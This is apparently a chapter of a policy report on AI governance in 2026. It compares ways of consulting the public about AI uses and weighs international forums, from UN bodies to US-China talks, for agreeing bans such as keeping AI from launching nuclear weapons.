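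Capture would probably show first in what the Panel leaves out. Outsiders should be suspicious if it repeatedly passes over a well-documented harm that involves a donor, or if a conclusion becomes milder between draft and publication without new evidence. They can spot these signs only if the Panel publishes its drafts, its reasons for choosing topics and its members' interests. Tucker and colleagues also want a standing committee that can exclude members from work in which they have a stake, and pooled funding so that no donor can pay for a particular report.

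The members' terms end in February 2029. If the Assembly then replaces those whose findings embarrassed powerful governments, their successors will have a reason to be more cautious.

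## Consulting the public and interested groups

A scientific panel can establish what a use of AI does, but to find out whether people would accept it, officials have to ask them. Officials can do this in four main ways. The costs below are rough estimates and differ a lot between countries.

| Method | Who takes part | Cost | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open call for comment | Anyone who hears of it and has time to answer | Low for the organiser; respondents give their time | Arguments, awkward cases and faults in a draft | The best-organised groups send the most answers |
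| Opinion survey | A sample meant to match the population | Thousands to tens of thousands of dollars in one country | How common an opinion is | Many people answer without having thought about the subject |
| Deliberative poll | A similar sample, surveyed before and after informed discussion | Several times as much as a survey | What people might think if they knew more | One-sided briefings can steer the result |
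| Citizens' assembly | Usually a few dozen to 150 people, chosen by lot | Hundreds of thousands to millions of dollars | Which compromises ordinary people can agree on, and why | The group is too small to measure national opinion |

### Open calls for comment

The European Commission held an open consultation while preparing guidelines on the practices that the AI Act forbids. It opened on 13 November 2024 (ACM, 2024), closed four weeks later and had 88 questions. *Analysis of EU AI Office stakeholder consultations* (2025), which the think tank CEPS wrote for the Commission, covers 383 responses. Industry bodies and organisations that supply or use AI sent 47.2% of them. People who described themselves simply as citizens sent 5.74%, or about 22 responses.

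Respondents were most helpful when they described real cases. On social scoring, some pointed to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which algorithms flagged families' claims and single mothers and poor families were treated unjustly. Many others asked the Commission to make clear that ordinary credit scoring and fraud prevention would remain legal. Drafters need both kinds of answer, regardless of who sends them. The totals are much less useful. When the Commission asked whether respondents knew of a real system that met every element of the social scoring ban, 74 said yes, 139 said no and 170 did not answer, but these figures don't measure how common social scoring is.

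The answers could not change the bans, which were already law. The Commission did draw on them for its guidelines, according to *European Commission releases analysis of stakeholder feedback on AI definitions* (2025), a notice from Malta's data protection authority, the IDPC. But the guidelines came out in February 2025, about eight weeks after the consultation closed, and the public had to wait until May for the CEPS analysis. AskTheEU's *Stakeholder consultations on AI guidelines* records that someone filed a formal request to read particular organisations' answers.

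In the summer of 2025, the European Commission asked whether the list of banned AI uses should change. It received 547 responses, and slightly more than 10% of respondents proposed new bans. According to a footnote in the Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), officials counted everyone who skipped the question as satisfied with the existing list. A company that answered only the questions about high-risk systems would therefore have been counted as supporting the current bans. Several respondents wanted to ban emotion recognition in migration control, but the Commission saw no immediate need because it lacked evidence that the existing rules were failing.

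Some respondents also complained about AI-generated nude images, and legislators banned "nudification" apps in July 2026. The consultation may not have prompted the ban, because the Commission also found the same abuse in external records of AI incidents, mainly an OECD database.

Organised campaigns can dominate an open consultation. The European Commission's *Public consultation on the Digital Fairness Act*, a summary of a consultation on consumer law, reports that 1,594 of 3,341 responses came from one campaign. The Commission sensibly analysed these separately. The respondents were real people with a right to complain, but adding their responses to the rest would have let the campaign's organisers decide what "most respondents" wanted.

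### Opinion surveys

Surveys avoid this problem by choosing whom to ask. The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, runs a survey series called Global Dialogues, which has no connection with the UN's Global Dialogue. In 2025 the series questioned more than 6,000 people in 70 countries over seven rounds. The organisation's *How the World Lives with AI* reports that 54% find AI companions acceptable for lonely people, while 17% accept AI romantic partners. It also reports that 80.7% consider AI a valuable educational tool for children, but 73.1% would actively discourage children from becoming emotionally attached to it. People evidently distinguish between uses of very similar software, and many would allow a use under certain conditions.

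The sixth round dealt with AI agents. The Collective Intelligence Project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* reports that around eight in ten respondents wanted agents to ask permission before acting in high-stakes matters such as handling money, even if that made the agents slower. Over the whole year, 37% of respondents thought that AI could make decisions for them better than their political representatives. This complicates the case for an absolute ban on AI government, although believing that AI would decide better is very different from wanting to put it in charge.

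The survey's sample is small for such broad conclusions. The Collective Intelligence Project told a reader that the sixth round had 1,000 participants from around 70 countries, an average of about 14 per country. The respondents also seem unusually attached to AI, since 67% said they used it for emotional support at least monthly. An online survey also cannot reach the roughly 2.2 billion people who have no internet access.

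Survey questions are also hard to translate. Lau and Nugroho, in *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI*, explain that a question people find clear and relevant in one country may confuse people in another. Gallup is nonetheless trying to ask comparable questions in more than 140 countries in 2026. General questions are easier to translate but less useful for deciding which uses to permit. For example, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* shows that in many of the 30 countries surveyed by the polling company Ipsos, more people thought in 2025 than in 2022 that AI's benefits outweigh its drawbacks, but a person who thinks so may still want to ban social scoring.

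Wording matters even more when money is at stake. In September 2024, Californians were debating SB 1047, a bill to make developers of the largest models guard against catastrophic harm. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation, had an obvious interest in the answer, so it polled 1,018 likely voters with an economist who opposed the bill. It published the main result as *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it*. Getting an opponent to help is one of the best safeguards against a loaded question, and other pollsters could easily copy it. Governor Gavin Newsom still vetoed the bill two weeks after the poll.

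### Deliberative polls

Some pollsters give people information before asking for their opinion. The Program for Public Consultation (2025) briefed Americans on AI's benefits and on concerns about it during a questionnaire. In a deliberative poll, organisers survey a sample, give the participants balanced briefing materials, let them discuss the subject in small groups and question experts, and then survey them again. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) points out that the result describes a hypothetical public, the one that would exist if everybody had the same chance to learn and discuss.

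In November 2025, Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab asked 503 people from the United States and India which tasks AI agents should do. Participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of medical and financial ones. In discussion they became open to these if there were safeguards, such as requiring the user to approve an action before the agent completes it. Cohere, Meta, Microsoft and three other companies partnered on the project, and academics and non-profit groups checked the briefings for balance. The lab's *People Shaping AI* quotes executives from Cohere and Meta praising the exercise, but it gives no percentages and names no product that a company changed as a result.

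A poll like this needs a control group, whose members answer both surveys without taking part in the discussions. Otherwise the organisers may mistake the effect of a news story for the effect of their briefings. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2024) had 1,545 participants and a control group of 1,108 for a forum on chatbots in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. The lab's October 2025 poll on Colorado's AI law was much smaller. *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* lists 202 participants from across the country and 52 from Colorado. With only 52 people, a result of 50% could be 14 points too high or too low.

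Discussion can make people more favourable to AI. Stanford's Center on Democracy, Development and the Rule of Law describes a controlled poll on using AI to place refugees, run a welfare-to-work programme and decide on parole, in which support rose as people learned more. Some opinions are harder to shift. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) reports that at a December 2024 workshop in Taiwan on AI regulation, only 30% of participants changed their view on whether to leave AI's effects on industry to the market.

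Because all this is expensive, some researchers have tried replacing the participants with AI. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) used the survey records of people in a real South Korean deliberative poll to create 498 artificial citizens per model. The simulated citizens reproduced neither the real panel's starting opinions nor the way those opinions changed. Using AI to moderate a discussion among real people is more promising, but *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (2025) found that people are less willing to join if AI runs it. Those who do join may be friendlier to AI than those who stay away, which is a serious drawback when AI is the subject.

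### A worked example

Suppose a government holds a deliberative poll on this question: "Should police be allowed to use live face recognition in railway stations to look for missing children, if a judge approves each search?" It recruits 200 people to discuss the question and another 200 as a control group. All the numbers are invented.

| | In favour before | In favour after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
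| Discussion group | 40% | 60% | +20 points |
| Control group | 41% | 46% | +5 points |

Support in the control group rose by 5 points without any discussion, perhaps because the police found a missing child that week. The best estimate of the effect of the briefings and discussion is therefore 20 − 5 = 15 points. With groups this small, the true effect could plausibly be from about 6 to 24 points, so the discussion probably raised support.

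The totals can also hide how many people changed their minds. In the discussion group, support rose from 80 people to 120. That could happen if 56 opponents became supporters and 16 supporters became opponents (80 + 56 − 16 = 120), in which case 72 people changed their minds although support rose by only 40. Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Polarization*, argue that researchers should check whether discussion changes who agrees with whom or shifts everyone's views in parallel. The 16 new opponents would deserve particular attention, because they may have noticed a danger that the drafters missed.

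The government may infer that more people would probably support this version of the rule if they were better informed. It cannot claim that 60% of the country supports it, since most people have not had the discussion. The poll also doesn't show support for using face recognition without a judge's approval or to catch pickpockets. And if the briefings described rescued children but not the innocent people whom police had stopped, the 15-point rise in support would mainly show how persuasive the briefings were.

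### Citizens' assemblies

Members of a citizens' assembly can reject the question's premises and write their own recommendations, which participants in a deliberative poll cannot normally do. Assemblies also take much more time. Britain's climate assembly of 2020 brought together 108 people over six weekends and cost about £520,000. France's climate convention of 2019–20, with 150 members, cost more than €5 million.

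Belgium held a citizens' panel on AI during its presidency of the EU Council. Sixty people chosen by lot met over three weekends between February and April 2024 and agreed on a set of messages about AI in Europe. The panel met too late to influence the AI Act's list of prohibited practices, because negotiators had settled the Act's main terms in December 2023.

An earlier British exercise was better timed, because it took place in 2019 while the country's data protection regulator was still preparing guidance on how organisations should explain decisions made with AI. Researchers working with the regulator convened two small assemblies, called citizens' juries, with 36 members in total. The jurors spent five days considering four uses of AI. They preferred accuracy to explanations for diagnosing strokes and matching kidneys to patients, but thought explanations at least as important as accuracy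 for hiring and criminal justice. Under the regulator's guidance, published in 2020, organisations should consider the context when they decide what to explain. Thirty-six people cannot represent British opinion, but the jurors gave reasons that a regulator could examine. A survey asking whether AI should be "explainable" would have missed the distinction they drew between uses.

An assembly can also be worldwide. In 2021, organisers used a lottery of places, weighted by population, to recruit 100 people from around the world to discuss climate change online. The assembly had no formal role in the UN climate talks. In *Consultation Response on UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, Davies (2026) urges the UN to draw on people's desire to be included in the debate about AI.

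### What followed the companies' experiments of 2023

AI companies have also tried some of these methods. In 2023, OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to test ways of letting the public shape how AI behaves. One team's report, *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023), describes large online discussions in which software looks for statements that people from opposing groups support. The same year, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, and Anthropic trained an experimental model on those principles.

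The practical effects were modest. Anthropic later added one principle from that experiment, on respect for disability rights, to the rules for its commercial models. In 2025, OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people about how its models should behave and revised parts of its written guidelines. Consultations have become larger. Anthropic surveyed 80,508 people in 159 countries about their hopes and fears for AI, according to IP Carrier's *Anthropic Survey Finds 81% of Respondents Think AI is Creating Value* (2026). But people who dislike AI are probably less likely to answer an AI company's questions, and a larger sample doesn't correct that bias.

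These exercises were mostly about how a model should treat its users. None gave the public a say in what armies or intelligence agencies may do with the models, which was the subject of Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon.

### The submissions to the Global Dialogue

The United Nations received 1,532 written submissions before the Global Dialogue met in Geneva in July 2026. They came from a much wider range of places than the responses to the Commission's consultations. *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026) reports that more than half came from Asia and Africa, and that civil society sent more than any other group.

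ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026) reports that governments put capacity-building first and most other groups put safety first, possibly because many governments lack the computers and trained staff to use or regulate AI, whereas campaigners and academics spend more of their time on its dangers. The consultation form, which OECD (2026) reproduces in its answer, let each respondent tick up to four of seven themes without ranking them, so "first" presumably means the theme that most respondents ticked. The UN's press release gives the order but not the numbers, so the difference may be smaller than it sounds. For example, if 80% of governments had ticked capacity-building and 78% safety, and the figures were reversed for companies, the two groups would have had different priorities despite agreeing almost completely.

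The ranking is also a poor guide to which uses people would permit, because a campaigner who wanted to ban face recognition and a company that wanted voluntary testing could both tick the theme "Safe, secure and trustworthy AI". The written answers are more informative. GSA (2026), the submission of the Global South Alliance, a civil society coalition, asked for agreed definitions of red lines and a shared understanding of how to put moratoria into practice. CCIA (2026), the submission of a group that represents technology companies, called for industry to take part "on equal footing with governments".

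More than 500 submissions included a request for the process to continue after July. The UN presented this as a point of consensus, but the request was easy to grant because a second Dialogue was already scheduled for May 2027.

Groups that sent submissions were not guaranteed a hearing at the Dialogue in Geneva. The day after the Dialogue, one of its co-chairs, Ambassador Egriselda López of El Salvador, acknowledged that indigenous peoples, environmental groups and women's groups had been missing, partly because of language barriers. Global Network Initiative's *Report on Designing AI Governance* records her remarks. It also records complaints from civil society organisations that they had no chance to engage and that some consultations were "more monologue than dialogue".

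Five civil society coalitions made similar criticisms in the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026). They said non-governmental participants had few opportunities to talk directly with governments. They asked the UN to help people from poorer countries get visas, to confirm speakers properly, and to give those who could not take the floor another way to contribute. The co-chair's admission makes these complaints credible, even though the organisations making them want a bigger role.

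The coalitions also wanted the co-chairs' summary to call for bans or moratoria on particular uses, including biometric mass surveillance, harmful social scoring and AI that helps with weapons of mass destruction. The UN lists four areas of "emerging convergence" from the summary, which include protecting children but none of these bans or moratoria. The UN says the submissions helped shape the agenda, but there is little sign that they influenced anyone's position on what to forbid.

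### Objections to consultation

*Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports that about half of the respondents to a global survey did not feel they understood AI. This is a good reason not to ask the public whether a model can help make a pathogen, but a weaker reason not to ask whether a welfare office may use AI to score its claimants, since claimants understand better than most engineers what losing a benefit would do to them. Briefings can supply many of the missing facts, but someone has to choose which facts to include.

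**Participants can be unrepresentative.** Open calls attract people with a stake in the outcome and the time to respond. Choosing people by lot helps, but anyone can decline, and those who accept may be more interested in politics or more trusting of the organisers than those who decline. Organisers can correct some of this imbalance by comparing the two groups' answers to an initial survey. For events like the one in Geneva, NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) recommended regional consultations and explicit targets for balance. With targets, the organisers could have seen which groups were missing before the meeting and invited them.

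Public consultations still favor lobbyists, because companies can pay staff to answer a consultation with 88 questions and most citizens can't. Officials need the companies' technical knowledge, but they can limit this advantage by publishing every answer and reporting each group's opinions separately, so that 100 companies with the same interest are not mistaken for the general public.

A government may consult the public and then not follow the advice. President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on the French climate convention's proposals "without filter", but he rejected some, and others reached parliament in a weaker form. Many members felt cheated. A government should not have to obey 150 unelected people, and a legislature that rejects their advice may be right. But the members can reasonably expect the government to explain what it rejected and why.

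### Telling influence from show

The easiest way to tell whether a consultation could change a decision is to check which came first. If the decision did, as with the AI Act and the Belgian panel, participants could at most affect how officials carry it out. The questions also matter, because an agency that asks only how to word a ban has already decided to have one. A serious organiser says beforehand who will decide and what they will do with the answers, and afterwards publishes the submissions and a reply to the main proposals.

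Even a detailed reply can be for show if officials accept only what they already planned to do. The best evidence of influence is a decision that went against the decision-maker's known wishes. South Korea's 2017 deliberative poll is a clear example. President Moon Jae-in had campaigned on stopping the construction of two nuclear reactors. His government paused the work and promised to respect the poll's result. In the end, about 60% of participants favoured finishing the reactors, and construction resumed.

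No government has made a comparable promise about the UN's consultations on AI, and the Dialogue's co-chairs could not make one on behalf of 193 states, but they could still respond to the submissions. Anyone can check whether they do by choosing a specific request, such as a moratorium on biometric mass surveillance, before the second Dialogue in New York in May 2027, and then seeing whether the new co-chairs' summary explains why it was taken up or left out.

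## Choosing the forum: the United Nations and its alternatives

A government that wants other countries to forbid some use of AI has to decide where to propose the ban. Every country can take part at the United Nations, which gives its decisions a strong claim to worldwide legitimacy, but 193 governments may take years to agree, and the text may be vague. A small group can agree much faster, but its rule binds only its members. According to the Scientific Panel, the United States and China have about 90% of the computing power in the world's largest AI supercomputers. They have about a fifth of the world's people. An agreement between them would cover most of the leading developers, but most of the people affected by those developers' systems would have no say in it.

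### How AI came onto the UN's agenda

The Security Council first met about AI in July 2023, eight months after the release of ChatGPT. China said that the technology should not become a "runaway horse", and the United States warned against using it to censor or repress people, according to Reuters' *UN Security Council meets for first time on AI risks* (2023).

The General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI, without a vote, in March 2024. The United States drafted it and more than 120 countries co-sponsored it. Most of the text is about using AI for economic and social development, but one paragraph calls on states to stop using AI systems that cannot comply with international human rights law. This is close to a red line, although the paragraph names no particular use, so a government that scores its citizens can claim that its system complies. In July 2024 the Assembly adopted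 a Chinese text on helping poorer countries build AI skills and infrastructure, again without a vote. In December it asked the Secretary-General to gather states' views on military AI.

World leaders promised the Global Dialogue and the Scientific Panel in the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement of September 2024. The General Assembly created both by consensus in August 2025, with resolution 79/325. The United States did not force a vote, perhaps because governments give up very little by agreeing to hold a discussion. But a month later, the US delegate rejected global governance of AI at the Security Council.

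Delegates to the Dialogue first met 22 months after the leaders' promise, and they had not come to negotiate a rule. At the rate of progress that the Scientific Panel reports, leading AI systems could by then handle software tasks between 9 and 45 times as long as when the promise was made.

### The Global Dialogue in Geneva

Sources disagree about how many people came to Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The United Nations counts delegations from 163 countries. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* gives the same number of countries, with over 3,000 participants and more than 60 ministers. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an article on the international law blog EJIL: Talk!, and *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), both report over 4,200 participants. The higher figure may include people who registered but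 did not attend. According to Tanner and colleagues, the United States took part at working level and sent a White House adviser, Katie Strickland, who spoke about AI adoption and economic growth.

The delegates did not vote or negotiate a text. The two co-chairs wrote an 18-page summary, published on 8 September, in which they identified four areas of "emerging convergence". UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists them:

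1. AI can do a lot for development, if countries weigh its risks and build the capacity to use it well.
2. Gaps in computing power, data and skills still determine which countries can develop and govern AI, and closing them will take investment and cooperation.
3. Governments and developers must respect human rights throughout the life of an AI system, and protect children in particular.
4. No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is a good place to bring them together.

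Few governments would object to any of these in public, but the agreement on human rights may be weaker than it looks. The EJIL: Talk! article compares countries' statements in Geneva. The EU, Australia and Uruguay based their approach on human rights law. The Group of 77 and China, which speaks for 134 developing countries, did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom, and neither did Japan or Türkiye. The article concludes that human rights divide the participants. That goes a little far, since leaving human rights out of a short speech hardly means that Japan opposes them, but the omissions show what governments put first. The article identifies access to AI technology as the one theme on which the Dialogue could deliver commitments, and a forum with those priorities is more likely to produce help with computing power than a list of bans.

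None of the four areas is a red line. Secretary-General António Guterres did mention red lines in his opening speech, although reports of it differ. IISD, a think tank that follows UN meetings, lists his four priorities as safety, red lines, capacity and transparency. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026) lists human rights instead of red lines. He probably meant red lines that protect human rights.

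Civil society groups were more specific. Participants at side meetings argued that some AI systems are fundamentally incompatible with human rights and that governments should prohibit them or impose moratoriums, according to Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together*. The coalitions that asked the co-chairs to include bans in their summary cited the Assembly's resolution of March 2024, according to CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*. The resolution was useful to cite because every government had let it pass.

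The Dialogue's second session will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, co-chaired by the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis, Mutryce Agatha Williams, and of South Korea, Jihoon Cha. They are supposed to work towards "common understandings" on priorities for AI governance, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026). Before the first session, the centre had proposed more ambitious results, including a global framework for evaluating the most advanced models and a declaration on information integrity. A shared way of testing models would help negotiators more than another list of themes. But the co-chairs have little time, because this will be the Dialogue's last session unless the Assembly extends its mandate.

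The Dialogue is still a useful place to find out which bans would have wide support, although it cannot adopt any of them and deals only with civilian AI. Pax Christi's *Governing AI in Geneva* reports that Guterres used his speech there to renew his appeal on autonomous weapons despite the civilian scope.

### The Human Rights Council and the Security Council

On 7 September 2026, the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, asked governments to agree on red lines for AI and to set up independent verification of AI safety. He addressed his call for common limits to governments that host AI companies or are involved in their supply chains, according to Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’* (2026). This group is much smaller than the UN's membership, and more powerful. It would include the Netherlands, where one company makes the machines that print the most advanced chips.

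Countries brought competing proposals on AI to the Human Rights Council's session that month. The Council does not appear to have agreed on any red lines since. Even a non-binding Council resolution could embarrass a government that uses AI against its own people, which neither the G7 nor a summit of AI ministers is set up to do.

The Security Council could issue a binding rule, but its members disagree about whether it should deal with AI. Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era* attributes the careful wording of an earlier Council statement on AI to these divisions. Russia has long held that the Council would duplicate work done elsewhere in the UN, according to Stimson Center's *AI on the Agenda*. France argued the opposite in September 2026, when it chaired the Council's first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. According to the Center on International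 Cooperation, France argued that AI makes dangerous expertise in hacking, biology and chemistry easier to obtain, which would bring the subject within the Council's responsibility for peace and security.

The experts at that meeting mostly proposed common ways of measuring and reporting danger. Yoshua Bengio wanted a shared definition of AI incidents and a shared system for reporting them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked for common standards for measuring what models can do, and for secure channels for governments and technical experts to warn each other about new vulnerabilities (Xinhua). The American representative, Michael Kratsios, said that rapid progress was no reason to pause, according to 尚 and 谭.

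AI came up again on 24 November, in an open debate on resolving conflicts at a time of rapid technological change. Guterres asked for common baselines for the most advanced systems, common methods to evaluate and verify their risks, and an international framework for managing those risks under independent oversight. He also wanted states to hold AI companies accountable, as they do makers of aircraft and medicines. He told the Council that connecting AI to nuclear command systems was "a recipe for catastrophe", according to Xinhua.

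Guterres can propose such a framework but can't create one. Neither meeting appears to have led to a binding decision.

### The G7 and the AI summits

The G7 consists of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the EU takes part in its meetings. Its leaders decide by agreement and issue declarations with no legal force. They can move quickly. They launched the Hiroshima AI Process in May 2023 and had a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI by the end of October. A framework for companies to report how they follow the code came later.

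But leaders can also lose interest quickly. Ministers updated the reporting framework in May 2026, but a month later, at the summit in Évian, France, the leaders did not mention the process in their texts, according to Tanner and colleagues. The leaders did call for a safer digital space for minors, and they committed to age-appropriate AI systems and coordinated measures against AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

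France invited executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and other companies to a working lunch with the leaders, and brought in India, Kenya, South Korea, Brazil and Egypt as partner countries. Including the companies is useful because the people who would have to carry out a rule can immediately say whether it is feasible. But they can also argue for a weaker rule, with no campaigners or citizens present to respond.

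The AI summits have reached more countries. At Bletchley in November 2023, 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on the risks of the most advanced AI. At the Seoul summit in 2024, companies made safety commitments. About 60 countries and organisations endorsed the Paris declaration in February 2025, but the United States and the United Kingdom refused. More than 80, including the United States and China, endorsed the Delhi summit's declaration in February 2026.

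None of these declarations is binding. The host also has a lot of influence over the subject, and the summits' names show how it has changed: Britain held an AI *Safety* Summit, France an AI *Action* Summit and India an AI *Impact* Summit. The organisers of the Global Call for AI Red Lines had hoped that states would endorse some first bans in Delhi, but the declaration there was mainly about spreading AI's benefits. A forum whose priorities change with each host is poorly suited to a campaign that needs several years to build support for a ban.

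### China's organisation and America's coalition

China and the United States have each started a group. China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it in Shanghai a year later. Asia Times refers to partnerships with 28 nations, probably because it does not count China. Chinese officials describe the organisation as a platform for cooperation on innovation and promise to help members build their own AI capability.

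Experts at a July meeting summarised by Tanner and colleagues noted that no Western country and few African ones had signed, and some thought the exercise was more about appearances than commitments. They also thought most of China's practical help had come from its companies' freely downloadable models. A government short of computing power may view the offer more favourably than a think tank does. A permanent organisation with a founding agreement could also adopt rules later, which would be harder for a summit that starts again each year in a new country.

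The US State Department coordinates Pax Silica, an initiative on supply chains for computer chips, AI and critical minerals. It began in December 2025 with a non-binding declaration and had 24 signatories by the end of June 2026, including the EU, Germany and the Netherlands. At its June summit, the United States and 34 other countries signed a statement supporting a pro-growth approach to AI. The State Department is offering grants of $1 million to $50 million for a system to speed up shipments of chips and minerals, starting with Panama's ports.

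Neither group has proposed banning any use of AI. Pax Silica could probably enforce a ban better than the UN, because its members control much of the equipment that AI developers need and could refuse to sell it to developers who broke the ban. Türk's appeal to countries in the supply chain would reach many of the same governments. But China would see a ban by Pax Silica as an attempt to hold back its industry, with some reason. Many signatories also joined to secure supplies, and after the US government held back one of Anthropic's models in June, they wanted reassurance that they would keep their access to American AI.

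The two groups have not completely split countries into rival camps, as some of the experts feared they would. El Salvador joined Pax Silica in June, and less than two weeks later its ambassador was co-chairing the Global Dialogue. However, each new forum makes it harder for small countries to keep up, since a foreign ministry with two officials working on technology can't send them to Geneva, Shanghai and Washington in the same month.

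### Talks between the United States and China

The first official talks on AI between the United States and China, in Geneva in May 2024, achieved little. The Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, and the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted the United States to lift its export controls, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026).

Six months later, at a meeting in Peru, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This is much narrower than a promise to keep AI out of nuclear command altogether, which is how people sometimes describe it. Both countries remain free to use AI to detect incoming missiles or recommend targets. The wording would also allow an officer to make the decision in four minutes with only an AI system's assessment to go on. The statement includes no definitions and no way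 to verify compliance. Still, it is the only limit on a military use of AI that the two countries' leaders have jointly endorsed.

In late 2025, the General Assembly voted on a resolution about the risks of building AI into nuclear command, control and communications. More than 110 states voted for it, but the United States and Russia, the two countries with the most nuclear warheads, voted against it.

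Presidents Trump and Xi returned to the subject when they met in Beijing in May 2026. A few days later, China's foreign ministry announced that they had agreed on an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* notes that neither side's official account of the meeting had explicitly mentioned technology. By then the two governments had gone two years without official talks on AI, which Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, finds remarkable given the growing number of incidents.

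At a summit in Washington in September, the US and Chinese leaders agreed on regular talks about the risks and benefits of AI and on a communication channel for AI incidents. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (Wu, 2026). *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides would call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. The Chinese government's version of the agreement still uses "AI", as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). On 11 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the AI talks had begun, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

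If an American company's AI agent accidentally broke into a Chinese power grid, Washington could use the incident channel to explain what had happened before Beijing concluded that it was under attack. But Berkowitz points out that the governments have not said which incidents would justify a call or what they would tell each other. The channel also does not forbid anything.

Some American experts want to keep the talks modest. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) recommend that the two sides exchange technical advice on shared dangers, such as cyberattacks and weapons-related misuse, without negotiating or discussing export controls. They also want each side to send both senior officials and technical experts, to avoid a repeat of 2024. The Carnegie Endowment rejects any deal in which the United States would sell China more advanced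 chips in return for promises on safety.

Talks with such a limited agenda have a better chance of surviving a quarrel over trade or Taiwan. But China wants the export controls lifted more than it wants technical advice. If the United States refuses to discuss the controls, it will have less to offer when it wants China to give up a use of AI that China values.

### Comparing the forums

| Forum | Who takes part | How it decides | Main results on AI |
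|---|---|---|---|
| UN General Assembly | 193 states | By vote, or by consensus if nobody asks for one | Non-binding resolutions; the Dialogue and the Scientific Panel |
| Global Dialogue | All UN members, with companies and civil society | It takes no decisions; the co-chairs write a summary | Four areas of "emerging convergence" |
| Human Rights Council | 47 elected states | By simple majority | A debate over competing proposals |
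| Security Council | 15 states | Nine votes and no veto | Debates |
| G7 | Seven states and the EU | Leaders must agree | A voluntary code for developers; promises on child safety |
| AI summits | Between 28 and more than 80 states, with companies | Each state chooses whether to endorse the declaration | Non-binding declarations; company commitments |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | 29 signatories | No record yet | A founding agreement |
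| Pax Silica | 24 signatories | Each state chooses whether to endorse a text | A non-binding declaration; a shipping project |
| US-China talks | Two states | Both must agree | The 2024 nuclear statement; an incident channel |

A forum's usefulness for a particular rule depends more on whether the states that could break the rule take part than on how many members it has. For some uses, only two or nine governments need to take part, but for others nearly all do, because a person can carry out the forbidden use with a downloaded model in any country that has no law against it.

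A small group can also settle the first version of an agreement while the issue is urgent, and the General Assembly can later invite all other countries to join. Countries left out of the drafting may resent this with good reason, since by then they can only accept the text or stay out. Starting in the General Assembly has problems too. Participants in the meeting described by Tanner and colleagues doubted that the Assembly would achieve anything substantial unless the United States and China first cooperated on specific issues. One speaker thought the UN's most plausible role was to coordinate the work of other bodies.

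### Nuclear launch: begin with the United States and China

Only the nine nuclear-armed states could break a rule that no AI system may decide to launch a nuclear weapon. Many other governments have already shown in the General Assembly that they care about the danger, but their signatures on a treaty would not make any missile safer.

The best place to start is therefore a meeting of the American and Chinese leaders, who are at least talking and can build on the sentence Biden agreed to in 2024. Trump could confirm it in his own name, and the two leaders could then add something more exact, for example that no AI system may send a launch order unless a person has given it. The new channel between the armed forces would suit the detailed work better than the AI talks, which are also supposed to deal with civilian incidents and which Bessent, a finance minister, has led for the United States.

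There is a good argument for starting with Russia instead, because Russia and the United States own nearly 90% of the world's nuclear warheads. But Russia wants each state to set its own controls over AI, and it has made no equivalent of the 2024 statement. Britain and France would be easier to bring in, since they made a similar commitment with the United States in 2022. An agreement among four of the five permanent members of the Security Council would put some pressure on Russia. If Russia joined, the five could ask the Council to turn the rule into a binding resolution, which would also cover India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan.

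People in countries without nuclear weapons would have no vote on these decisions, although a launch by mistake could kill them. That is unfair, but a universal negotiation would not protect them any better if the nuclear powers stayed away. Their governments can use the General Assembly to ask every year what the nuclear powers have done.

### AI-made images of child abuse: go to the General Assembly

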